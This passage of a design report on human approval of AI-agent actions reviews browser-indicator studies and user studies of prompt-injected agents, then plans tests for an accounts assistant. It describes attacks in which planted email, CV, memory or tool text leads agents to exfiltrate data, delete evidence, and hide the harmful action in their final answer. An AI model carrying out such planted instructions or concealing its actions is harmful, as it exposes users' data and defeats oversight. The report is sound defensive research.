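The error rates don't transfer directly to daily use either. Half the proposals in the study were hostile, and the volunteers had good reason to be suspicious. Suppose one proposal in a thousand is hostile, or about 14 of the year's 13,800. If the Ledger's rates still held, the user would approve three or four of them and refuse nearly 2,000 harmless actions, more than eight every working day. Nobody would keep refusing that much legitimate work. Users would start to approve more readily, and the unsafe approval rate would rise by an amount that can't be predicted from the study.

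Asking less often helps with both problems if the software removes the right prompts. Suppose it can decide 59 of the 60 daily requests itself and approves only harmless ones. The user then sees 230 prompts a year, which take about two hours with the Ledger. If all 14 hostile proposals are among them, roughly one prompt in 17 is hostile instead of one in a thousand, so a careful look is much more likely to find one. In practice the software should refuse most of the 14 itself, so the user would see even fewer prompts.

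A hijacked agent can also send repeated approval requests to wear the user down. Kodathala and colleagues' gateway therefore limits the number of waiting requests, merges duplicates and locks the agent out after repeated refusals. In their simulations, an agent that kept asking still got approval 45 to 60 per cent of the time. The approver was a simple model of a person, so the exact rate isn't reliable, but a limit on requests can't replace a rule that blocks the harmful action outright.

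The accounts assistant should produce no approval prompts in an ordinary week, because the contract covers the reading, the adding up and the one email to the auditor. A prompt should appear when the assistant needs a recipient that no trusted source can confirm, or when the record of what went into a file is incomplete. If the bookkeeper starts to see several prompts a day, the designer should find and fix the missing address or badly written rule that causes them.

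## Testing whether people see the boundary and act on it

The accounts screen marks every outside mail, and the approval card shows where an address came from. These protect the ledger only if the bookkeeper notices them, understands them and refuses the action. Browser makers have worked for decades on a similar problem, which is how to show people whether a site is genuine before they type a password. Most of the signs researchers tested had little effect on what people did.

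### Signs that nobody missed

Browsers have long shown a padlock when a page arrives over HTTPS, the web's encrypted protocol. Schechter, Dhamija and colleagues (2007), in *The Emperor's New Security Indicators*, tested whether people notice when it is missing. They asked 67 customers of one bank to do routine tasks on its website, such as looking up a balance, and gradually removed security signs. Nobody withheld a password when the padlock and the other HTTPS signs disappeared. Next, the researchers removed a picture that each customer had chosen to appear above the password box. The bank told customers to check for this picture before typing. Of 25 people using their own accounts, 23 typed their passwords without the picture.

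These people knew about the picture, because the researchers had turned away eleven applicants who didn't know the feature or had never used it. But someone looking up a balance has little reason to think about a picture that isn't there. So the accounts assistant should print where a recipient's address came from, rather than depend on the bookkeeper noticing that the words "from your address book" are missing.

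The padlock also means less than many people think. It shows that the connection is encrypted and that the site controls the address in the bar, but a scammer can get the certificate needed to display it for a lookalike address. Thompson, Shelton and colleagues (2019), in *The Web's Identity Crisis*, note that such certificates are cheap and easy to get. *Extended-validation certificates* were supposed to give people more information. Before issuing one, the certificate company checks which legal entity runs the site, and the browser then shows that entity's name beside the address.

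Thompson and colleagues at Google tested whether seeing the company name changed what Chrome users did. They hid it from 1 per cent of the people on Chrome's standard release and compared them with another 1 per cent who still saw it. Over two weeks in January 2019, with millions of browsers in each group, they recorded how often people left a page, submitted a form, filled in a stored credit card or downloaded a file. Hiding the name made no significant difference to most of these measures. People who saw the name opened the panel with details about the site more often. Among the 20 most visited sites with such certificates, one lost a few visits when its name was hidden, which is about what chance would produce across 20 sites.

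The experiment used genuine sites with correct addresses, so it doesn't show what people would do at an obviously wrong address. But it closely imitates an attack that copies everything except the certificate, and the participants didn't know they were being tested. Surveys of more than 1,800 people also found no sign that the company name made people more comfortable logging in. Even a correct name could confuse people, as when the finance site mint.com appeared as "Intuit Inc." By the time of the study, Safari had stopped showing the name, and the Brave browser had chosen not to show it.

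Changing how Chrome displays web addresses didn't help in a study by Thompson and colleagues. They showed more than 1,000 people designs meant to draw attention to the part of the address that identifies the site, and found no significant differences between the designs. Reynolds, Kumar and colleagues (2020) report in *Measuring Identity Confusion with Uniform Resource Locators* that people are confident they can tell a site's identity from its address, but that several ways of disguising an address mislead them. Users may therefore tell a designer that they understand the source marks when they don't.

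A browser can also stop the user with a full-page warning. Thompson and colleagues consider this more promising than an unobtrusive sign that a site is safe, though people click through warnings too. In older tests, about 30 per cent of people ignored warnings about expired or mismatched certificates, and most people didn't understand them.

Habituation, the decline in attention to a signal that people see often, probably makes this worse. Hossain and colleagues cite research by Böhme and Köpsell in which people accepted consent dialogs without much thought when the dialogs looked like familiar boilerplate. The practitioners in *Let the Agent Do It?* also said they became less careful over time, though their self-reports can't show how quickly attention falls.

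Many firms put an "external sender" banner on every email from outside, which is the closest equivalent to a source mark on supplier mail. Controlled evidence on whether these banners work is scarce, so they aren't evidence for or against source marks. A large firm could test them by copying the Chrome experiment, hiding the banner from a random group of employees and comparing how often each group follows links in simulated scam emails.

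### Working with a compromised agent

In the browser studies, people faced a suspicious site directly, whereas an attack on an agent reaches them through an assistant they have asked for help. Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Are You Sure?*, studied this with 303 people recruited through Prolific, a site for paid research participants. They built a simulated workplace called HAT-Lab, with nine tasks and an agent for each. Every participant did three of the tasks, all with compromised agents.

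In five tasks, the attacker planted text in something the agent read. For example, a hidden layer in one applicant's CV led a recruitment agent to rank that applicant higher. Three other attacks used the agent's memory or its record of earlier material, and the last used a tool description that made a taxi company's competitor look ten dollars more expensive. In the task closest to the accounts office, an email contained instructions to collect personal information from other emails, send it to the attacker, and then delete both the instructions and the reply.

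The researchers compared three kinds of warning, showing each participant only one. Afterwards they asked whether the participant had noticed anything unusual or questionable in the agent's output. "Yes" and "unsure" both counted as noticing. A stricter measure counted only participants who could also describe the attack correctly.

| Warning | When it appeared | Noticed something | Also described the attack |
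|---|---|---|---|
| Static disclaimer | Once, at the start | 8.6% | 2.7% |
| Persistent reminder | Beside every answer | 20.0% | Between the other two |
| Interactive alert | On suspicious output, stopping the work | 25.0% | 17.2% |

The two widely quoted figures, 8.6 and 2.7 per cent, measure different things, and both apply only to the static disclaimer. Only 24 per cent of the group given that disclaimer said they had seen it.

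Li and colleagues describe these figures as shares of participants, but they are almost certainly shares of encounters with an attack. The disclaimer group had 183 people, and no whole number of people out of 183 gives 8.6 per cent. With three tasks each, they had 549 encounters, and 47 of 549 is 8.6 per cent. Li and colleagues also count 85 of the 303 participants, or 28 per cent, as having perceived an attack. That is consistent with the figures per encounter if many of those 85 noticed something in one task and missed it in the others. The bookkeeper's chance of catching a particular attack would then be closer to one in twelve than to one in four, unless something interrupts her.

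The comparison between warnings has some weaknesses. The paper gives the group sizes as 101, 103 and 99 in one place and as 183, 60 and 60 in another, so it isn't clear how many people were randomly assigned to each group. Because every task contained an attack, the study can't show how often a warning makes people suspicious of an honest agent. At least one questionnaire revealed the attack in its last question. If people filled it in before starting the next task, they knew what kind of thing to look for.

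Still, general suspicion alone can't explain the rise in correct descriptions from 2.7 to 17.2 per cent. Both recurring warnings did better than the disclaimer, but it is less clear which of the two to choose. Their rates of 20 and 25 per cent correspond to about 36 and 45 of 180 encounters, a difference that chance could easily produce.

The alert helped most where people could check the result quickly. In a web search task where the agent invented its sources, the share of people who noticed the problem rose from 9.8 per cent with the disclaimer to 50 per cent with the alert. In the email task it rose only from 9.3 to 15 per cent, which would be about three people out of 20. Li and colleagues attribute this to the effort of checking an email. The agent had also deleted the evidence in that task, so people who checked had little to find. A record that software keeps outside the agent would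 have given them something to check.

Confidence and technical knowledge did not appear to help people notice attacks. Before the tasks, 75.3 per cent of participants said they felt confident about spotting problems with AI. Those with high confidence noticed 8.0 per cent of attacks, and the others noticed 8.9 per cent. Li and colleagues also conclude that technical experts do worse than other people, because with the disclaimer experts noticed 6.8 per cent of attacks and the others noticed 9.6 per cent. That gap could be due to chance, but nothing in the figures suggests that trained accountants would do much better than the bookkeeper.

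The most awkward result for this kind of interface is that people who saw the reminder or the alert and still missed the attack often came away trusting agents more. One said the alert had made them more aware of threats and improved their overall sense of safety. Li and colleagues suggest that people take a warning as evidence of a well-made system. The bookkeeper might react to source marks in the same way and check less because the screen looks well made. A test therefore has to measure what she does, since a rise in her trust could mean either that the marks work or that they have made her less careful.

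### Hidden in plain sight

An attacker can leave the planted text visible to people. In *The Obvious Invisible Threat*, Chen, Ma and colleagues (2025) put instructions to provide sensitive data into ordinary-looking privacy policies that popped up before a task was finished. The instructions came with a plausible reason, such as checking the user's identity. The researchers tested this on six agents and asked 39 people to do the same tasks themselves.

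Of the 39 people, 38 accepted the policy, and 35 (89.7 per cent of all 39) then entered sensitive information that the task didn't call for. The agents' failure rates ranged from 18 per cent for OpenAI's Operator to 74 per cent for an agent running Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Those models are old, so the rates are weak evidence about current agents.

These results don't show that people are easier to fool than agents, because failure was defined differently for each. An agent failed only if it carried out the planted instruction, while a person failed by accepting the policy and then giving away data, perhaps without having read the policy. The participants also used invented identities, so they had nothing of their own at risk. Schechter and colleagues found that people playing a role behave less securely than people whose own accounts are at stake. The comparison for another attack, a preselected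 paid subscription, is unusable because the paper gives the human failure rate as 35.9 per cent in its text and 76.9 per cent in its table.

The acceptance rate matters more to a designer than the comparison, because nearly all of those people agreed to the planted text even though it was on their screens. A complete copy of what the model read helps the bookkeeper investigate a problem, but the designer can't expect her to find the problem by reading it.

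### A permanent mark or an occasional alarm

A *permanent signal* is always on the screen, like the words "supplier mail, information only". An *exceptional signal* appears only under certain conditions, like a card that stops the agent when it tries to use an unconfirmed address. In the slides for their talk, Thompson and colleagues compare a car's "check engine" light with an imaginary light labeled "engine OK". Drivers would soon stop looking at the "engine OK" light and wouldn't notice when it went out.

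Chrome has moved in this direction. The slides show the word "Secure" beside the padlock in Chrome 67, the padlock alone from Chrome 69, and a plan to eventually show nothing. The browser would then mark only pages with a problem. The accounts office has an even stronger reason to save the bookkeeper's attention, because nine supplier emails a week produce more than 450 identical marks a year, almost all on legitimate ones.

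The best argument for permanent marks is that a warning depends on detecting the attack. A browser can determine with certainty whether a connection is encrypted, but an assistant has no equally reliable way to detect an attack in an email, and the swindler can practise on the same detector until an attack gets through. If the bookkeeper learns to expect a warning whenever there is danger, she may take the absence of one as a sign of safety. Permanent marks don't create that expectation. They also let her look up details when she is already suspicious, much as Chrome's users clicked on the company name to see more.

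HAT-Lab leaves open whether people notice and act on a visible trust boundary, because its persistent reminder and its alert both warned about risk in general and didn't show where a sentence had come from. The reminder helped people notice attacks nearly as well as the alert did. Every task contained an attack, so the study also couldn't test whether false alarms would make people trust the alert less.

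Still, the browser evidence transfers in part. The bookkeeper is as busy as the bank's customers were, so she will probably overlook marks at the edge of her screen and won't notice when one disappears. The failure of the company name transfers less well, because the name answered a question that people had no reason to ask on a familiar site, and it applied to the whole page. No browser study tested a label like "appears only in supplier mail 9", which concerns one address at the moment when she must decide whether to use it.

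The case against alarms is also weaker if the alarm doesn't try to detect attacks. Ordinary software can check whether an address appears in a supplier's mail but in no trusted source, whatever the mail says. The assistant should interrupt the bookkeeper only when an action would use such a value. It should also show unobtrusive source marks for reference, but the safety of the ledger should not depend on them.

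This only works if the interruptions stay rare. In the benchmark that Ahn and Lee examined, more than half of the sensitive values in correct solutions came from outside the user's request. If every outside value triggered an interruption, people would soon ignore the interruptions as they do permanent marks. The trigger has to be narrower, such as an address that the system can't confirm against the address book or any other trusted record.

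### Checking the labels first

Before testing with users, the designer should check that the labels are correct, because wrong labels will mislead even careful users. One way is to plant a different nonsense word everywhere outside text can enter: the body of an email, the subject line, the sender's display name, an attachment's file name, the properties of a PDF, an image description, and white text. The designer then runs the agent and searches the model's exact input for each word. Every occurrence should have the right label, and the bookkeeper should be able to find it through the source mark.

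The tester should then put the words through everything that happens to text in practice, by copying them into the request box, having the agent summarise them, and saving them to memory and looking again in the next session. A translation or summary may remove the nonsense word, so in those cases the tester has to check the label on the result.

If none of $n$ independent checks finds a missing label, the true miss rate could still be as high as

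$$p \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

at 95 per cent confidence. After 300 clean checks, up to 1 per cent of passages might still lack a label. An average is not enough either. If the software labels every mail body but never a calendar title, an attacker will use calendar titles, so each route needs its own checks.

### A task that doesn't mention security

People who know they are in a security test will look for attacks, so the study should give them ordinary work and a reason to finish it. Shome, Krishnan and Das (2026), in *Why Johnny Can't Use Agents*, watched 31 people use two commercial agents. The researchers chose tasks that were familiar to non-specialists, feasible in 20 minutes, and important enough for participants to care about the result. Participants planned a holiday, prepared slides or decided how to spend $2,000 on their own development.

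People who do bookkeeping are the natural participants for a test of the accounts assistant. They could total a week of invoices for an invented firm and send the figures to its auditor, with a small bonus for correct totals. The test should also include the assistant's usual messages, because users have to notice a source mark among them. Shome and colleagues found that agents overwhelmed people with communication.

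The consent form can be honest without revealing the study's purpose. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* told participants that the study concerned collaboration with an AI assistant and that there were no right or wrong answers. They then followed the assistant through 18 actions in one simulated day, from the morning inbox to evening travel plans, as if supervising a new assistant. Questions about security should come at the end, followed by an explanation of the study's real purpose.

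People are careless with invented data, so a test in a real office would be better evidence. Schechter and colleagues let some participants use their own bank accounts, with the rule that the researchers could deceive them only into believing they were *less* safe than they really were. A firm could follow the same rule by planting proposals that use addresses it controls and having ordinary software stop every harmful email, even after the employee has approved it.

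In a test of whether users notice an attack, the agent's final message shouldn't reveal it. If the agent said that it had sent a ledger to a new address, the test would be too easy. In the competition behind *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026), an attack counted as a success only if the agent took the harmful action and concealed it in its final answer.

### What to count

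The main result is the unsafe approval rate, but it can fall simply because people approve less of everything. Suppose people approve 40 per cent of harmful proposals and 90 per cent of harmless ones. A new label makes them nervous, and they refuse a fifth of what they would otherwise have approved. Unsafe approvals fall to 32 per cent, but legitimate approvals also fall to 72 per cent, and people are no better at telling the two apart. The designer should report both rates and decide before the test how large a loss of legitimate approvals is acceptable.

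Approvals alone don't show why people made their decisions. Someone may refuse a harmful email because the file name looked odd, without ever seeing the source mark. After some of the decisions, researchers should ask participants where the recipient's address came from, who could have changed it, and what the recipient would get, then check the answers against the software's record. These questions also teach people what to look at, so it is better to ask them late in the study or use a separate group.

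The test should measure confidence as well. Hossain and colleagues cite a study by Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues in which a display helped people find an agent's errors faster but also made them more confident when they were wrong. The *Brier score* measures this. For each decision $i$, the participant states a probability $c_i$ that the decision is right, and $o_i$ is 1 if it was right and 0 if it wasn't. The score is

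$$B = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(c_i - o_i)^2$$

and lower is better. Somebody who is 90 per cent sure adds 0.01 to the sum when right and 0.81 when wrong. Always saying "50 per cent" gives a score of 0.25. In the Ledger study the score was 0.210 for the conventional prompt and 0.143 for the Ledger, so the better-informed people were also better at judging their own decisions.

Asking people whether they like the marks or would check them can't replace any of these measures. In *Tracking Risky Behavior On The Web* (2015), Kelley and Bertenthal study the difference between what users say and what they do, and note that even people who know what the browser's signs mean sometimes ignore them.

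### Faking the trusted display

A trusted display area stops outside text from producing the real marks, but the bookkeeper may still accept a copy that appears elsewhere. So the test should include an attempt to imitate the display. Someone who did not design it gets a day to make the most convincing fake that a supplier's email could contain, such as a picture of an approval card with the auditor's name, or a sentence that makes the model write "recipient verified" with a green tick.

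Participants then see the fake card while they work. The designer compares how many approve the harmful action with the fake on the screen and how many approve it without the fake. If the fake raises the approval rate, people are treating a picture of the card as evidence that the request is real. The designer also needs to test the genuine card, because people who have learned to distrust everything may refuse real requests.

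A second trial copies the bank study. For some participants, the software leaves out the mark beside the recipient. For others, it changes the mark from "from your address book" to "appears only in supplier mail 9". Judging by the browser evidence, hardly anyone will notice the missing mark. The designer needs to know whether people notice the changed one. If they don't, the mark needs a different place or wording, or the software itself has to stop the action.

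### Weeks instead of minutes

A session of 20 or 40 minutes measures how people treat a new display. Li and colleagues leave vigilance over weeks or months to later research, and the Ledger study also lasted only one session per person. The designer needs to know whether the bookkeeper still reads the card after seeing fifty harmless ones.

Harmful proposals also have to be much rarer than in the Ledger study. If one prompt in 17 is hostile, as in the earlier calculation for an assistant that asks only at the boundary, a person has to see 102 prompts to encounter six hostile ones, which takes about five months at one prompt a day. Five prompts a day for four weeks is a practical compromise, though people will probably stay more alert than they would in real use, where attacks are rarer still.

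The hostile proposals should arrive at random times, and different participants should get the same proposals in different weeks. Otherwise, a harder case in the fourth week would look like declining attention. The designer can compare each interface's unsafe approval rate in the first and last weeks. An alarm that works well at first but badly after a month may be worse than one that is less effective at first but doesn't get worse.

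### How many people the test needs

Small studies often can't distinguish a useful interface from a useless one. Take the difference between the chronological log and the Ledger, 32.5 and 24.2 per cent of harmful proposals approved. For an 80 per cent chance of detecting a true difference of that size, with the usual 5 per cent significance level, the number of independent harmful decisions for each interface is

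$$n = \frac{(1.96 + 0.84)^2\,\big[p_1(1-p_1) + p_2(1-p_2)\big]}{(p_1 - p_2)^2}$$

With $p_1 = 0.325$ and $p_2 = 0.242$, this gives about 460.

Six decisions by one person are not independent, because a careful person tends to be careful every time. If $m$ is the number of harmful decisions per person and $\rho$ is the correlation between them, the required number grows by the factor $1 + (m-1)\rho$. With six decisions and an assumed correlation of 0.1, the factor is 1.5, so each interface needs

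$$\frac{460 \times 1.5}{6} = 115 \text{ people}$$

Comparing two interfaces would take 230 people. The Ledger study had 20 people per interface. Under the same assumptions, its chance of detecting this difference was only about one in five, so its uncertain result doesn't count against the Ledger's arrangement.

The correlation is a guess until somebody measures it, and it changes the answer a good deal:

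| Correlation within a person | People needed per interface |
|---|---|
| 0.05 | 96 |
| 0.1 | 115 |
| 0.3 | 192 |

The size of the effect matters even more, and small studies can exaggerate it. If the true fall were only from 32.5 to 27.5 per cent, each interface would need about 1,310 independent decisions, or nearly 330 people at a correlation of 0.1. A pilot study can estimate the correlation, but the designer should plan the full study to detect the smallest improvement worth building.

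Hossain and colleagues could not claim that the Ledger kept the loss of legitimate approvals within five percentage points. If the true approval rate is 87.5 per cent with and without the change, a designer needs about 690 independent harmless decisions per interface to show this. At six decisions per person, and allowing for correlation between each person's decisions, that takes about 170 people, more than the main test requires. Over four weeks, however, each person makes about 94 harmless decisions, so about 75 people are enough even with the same correlation. The 115 people included to test the harmful proposals would therefore be sufficient.

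Most firms can't recruit 230 bookkeepers for a month, but a small test can still find gross failures. If eight of ten people approve the mail to the swindler's address, or can't say where that address came from, the screen has to change, and no larger sample is needed to show it. But if all ten refuse it, the true unsafe approval rate could still be above 25 per cent, so the firm shouldn't remove any of the software's own limits based on that result.
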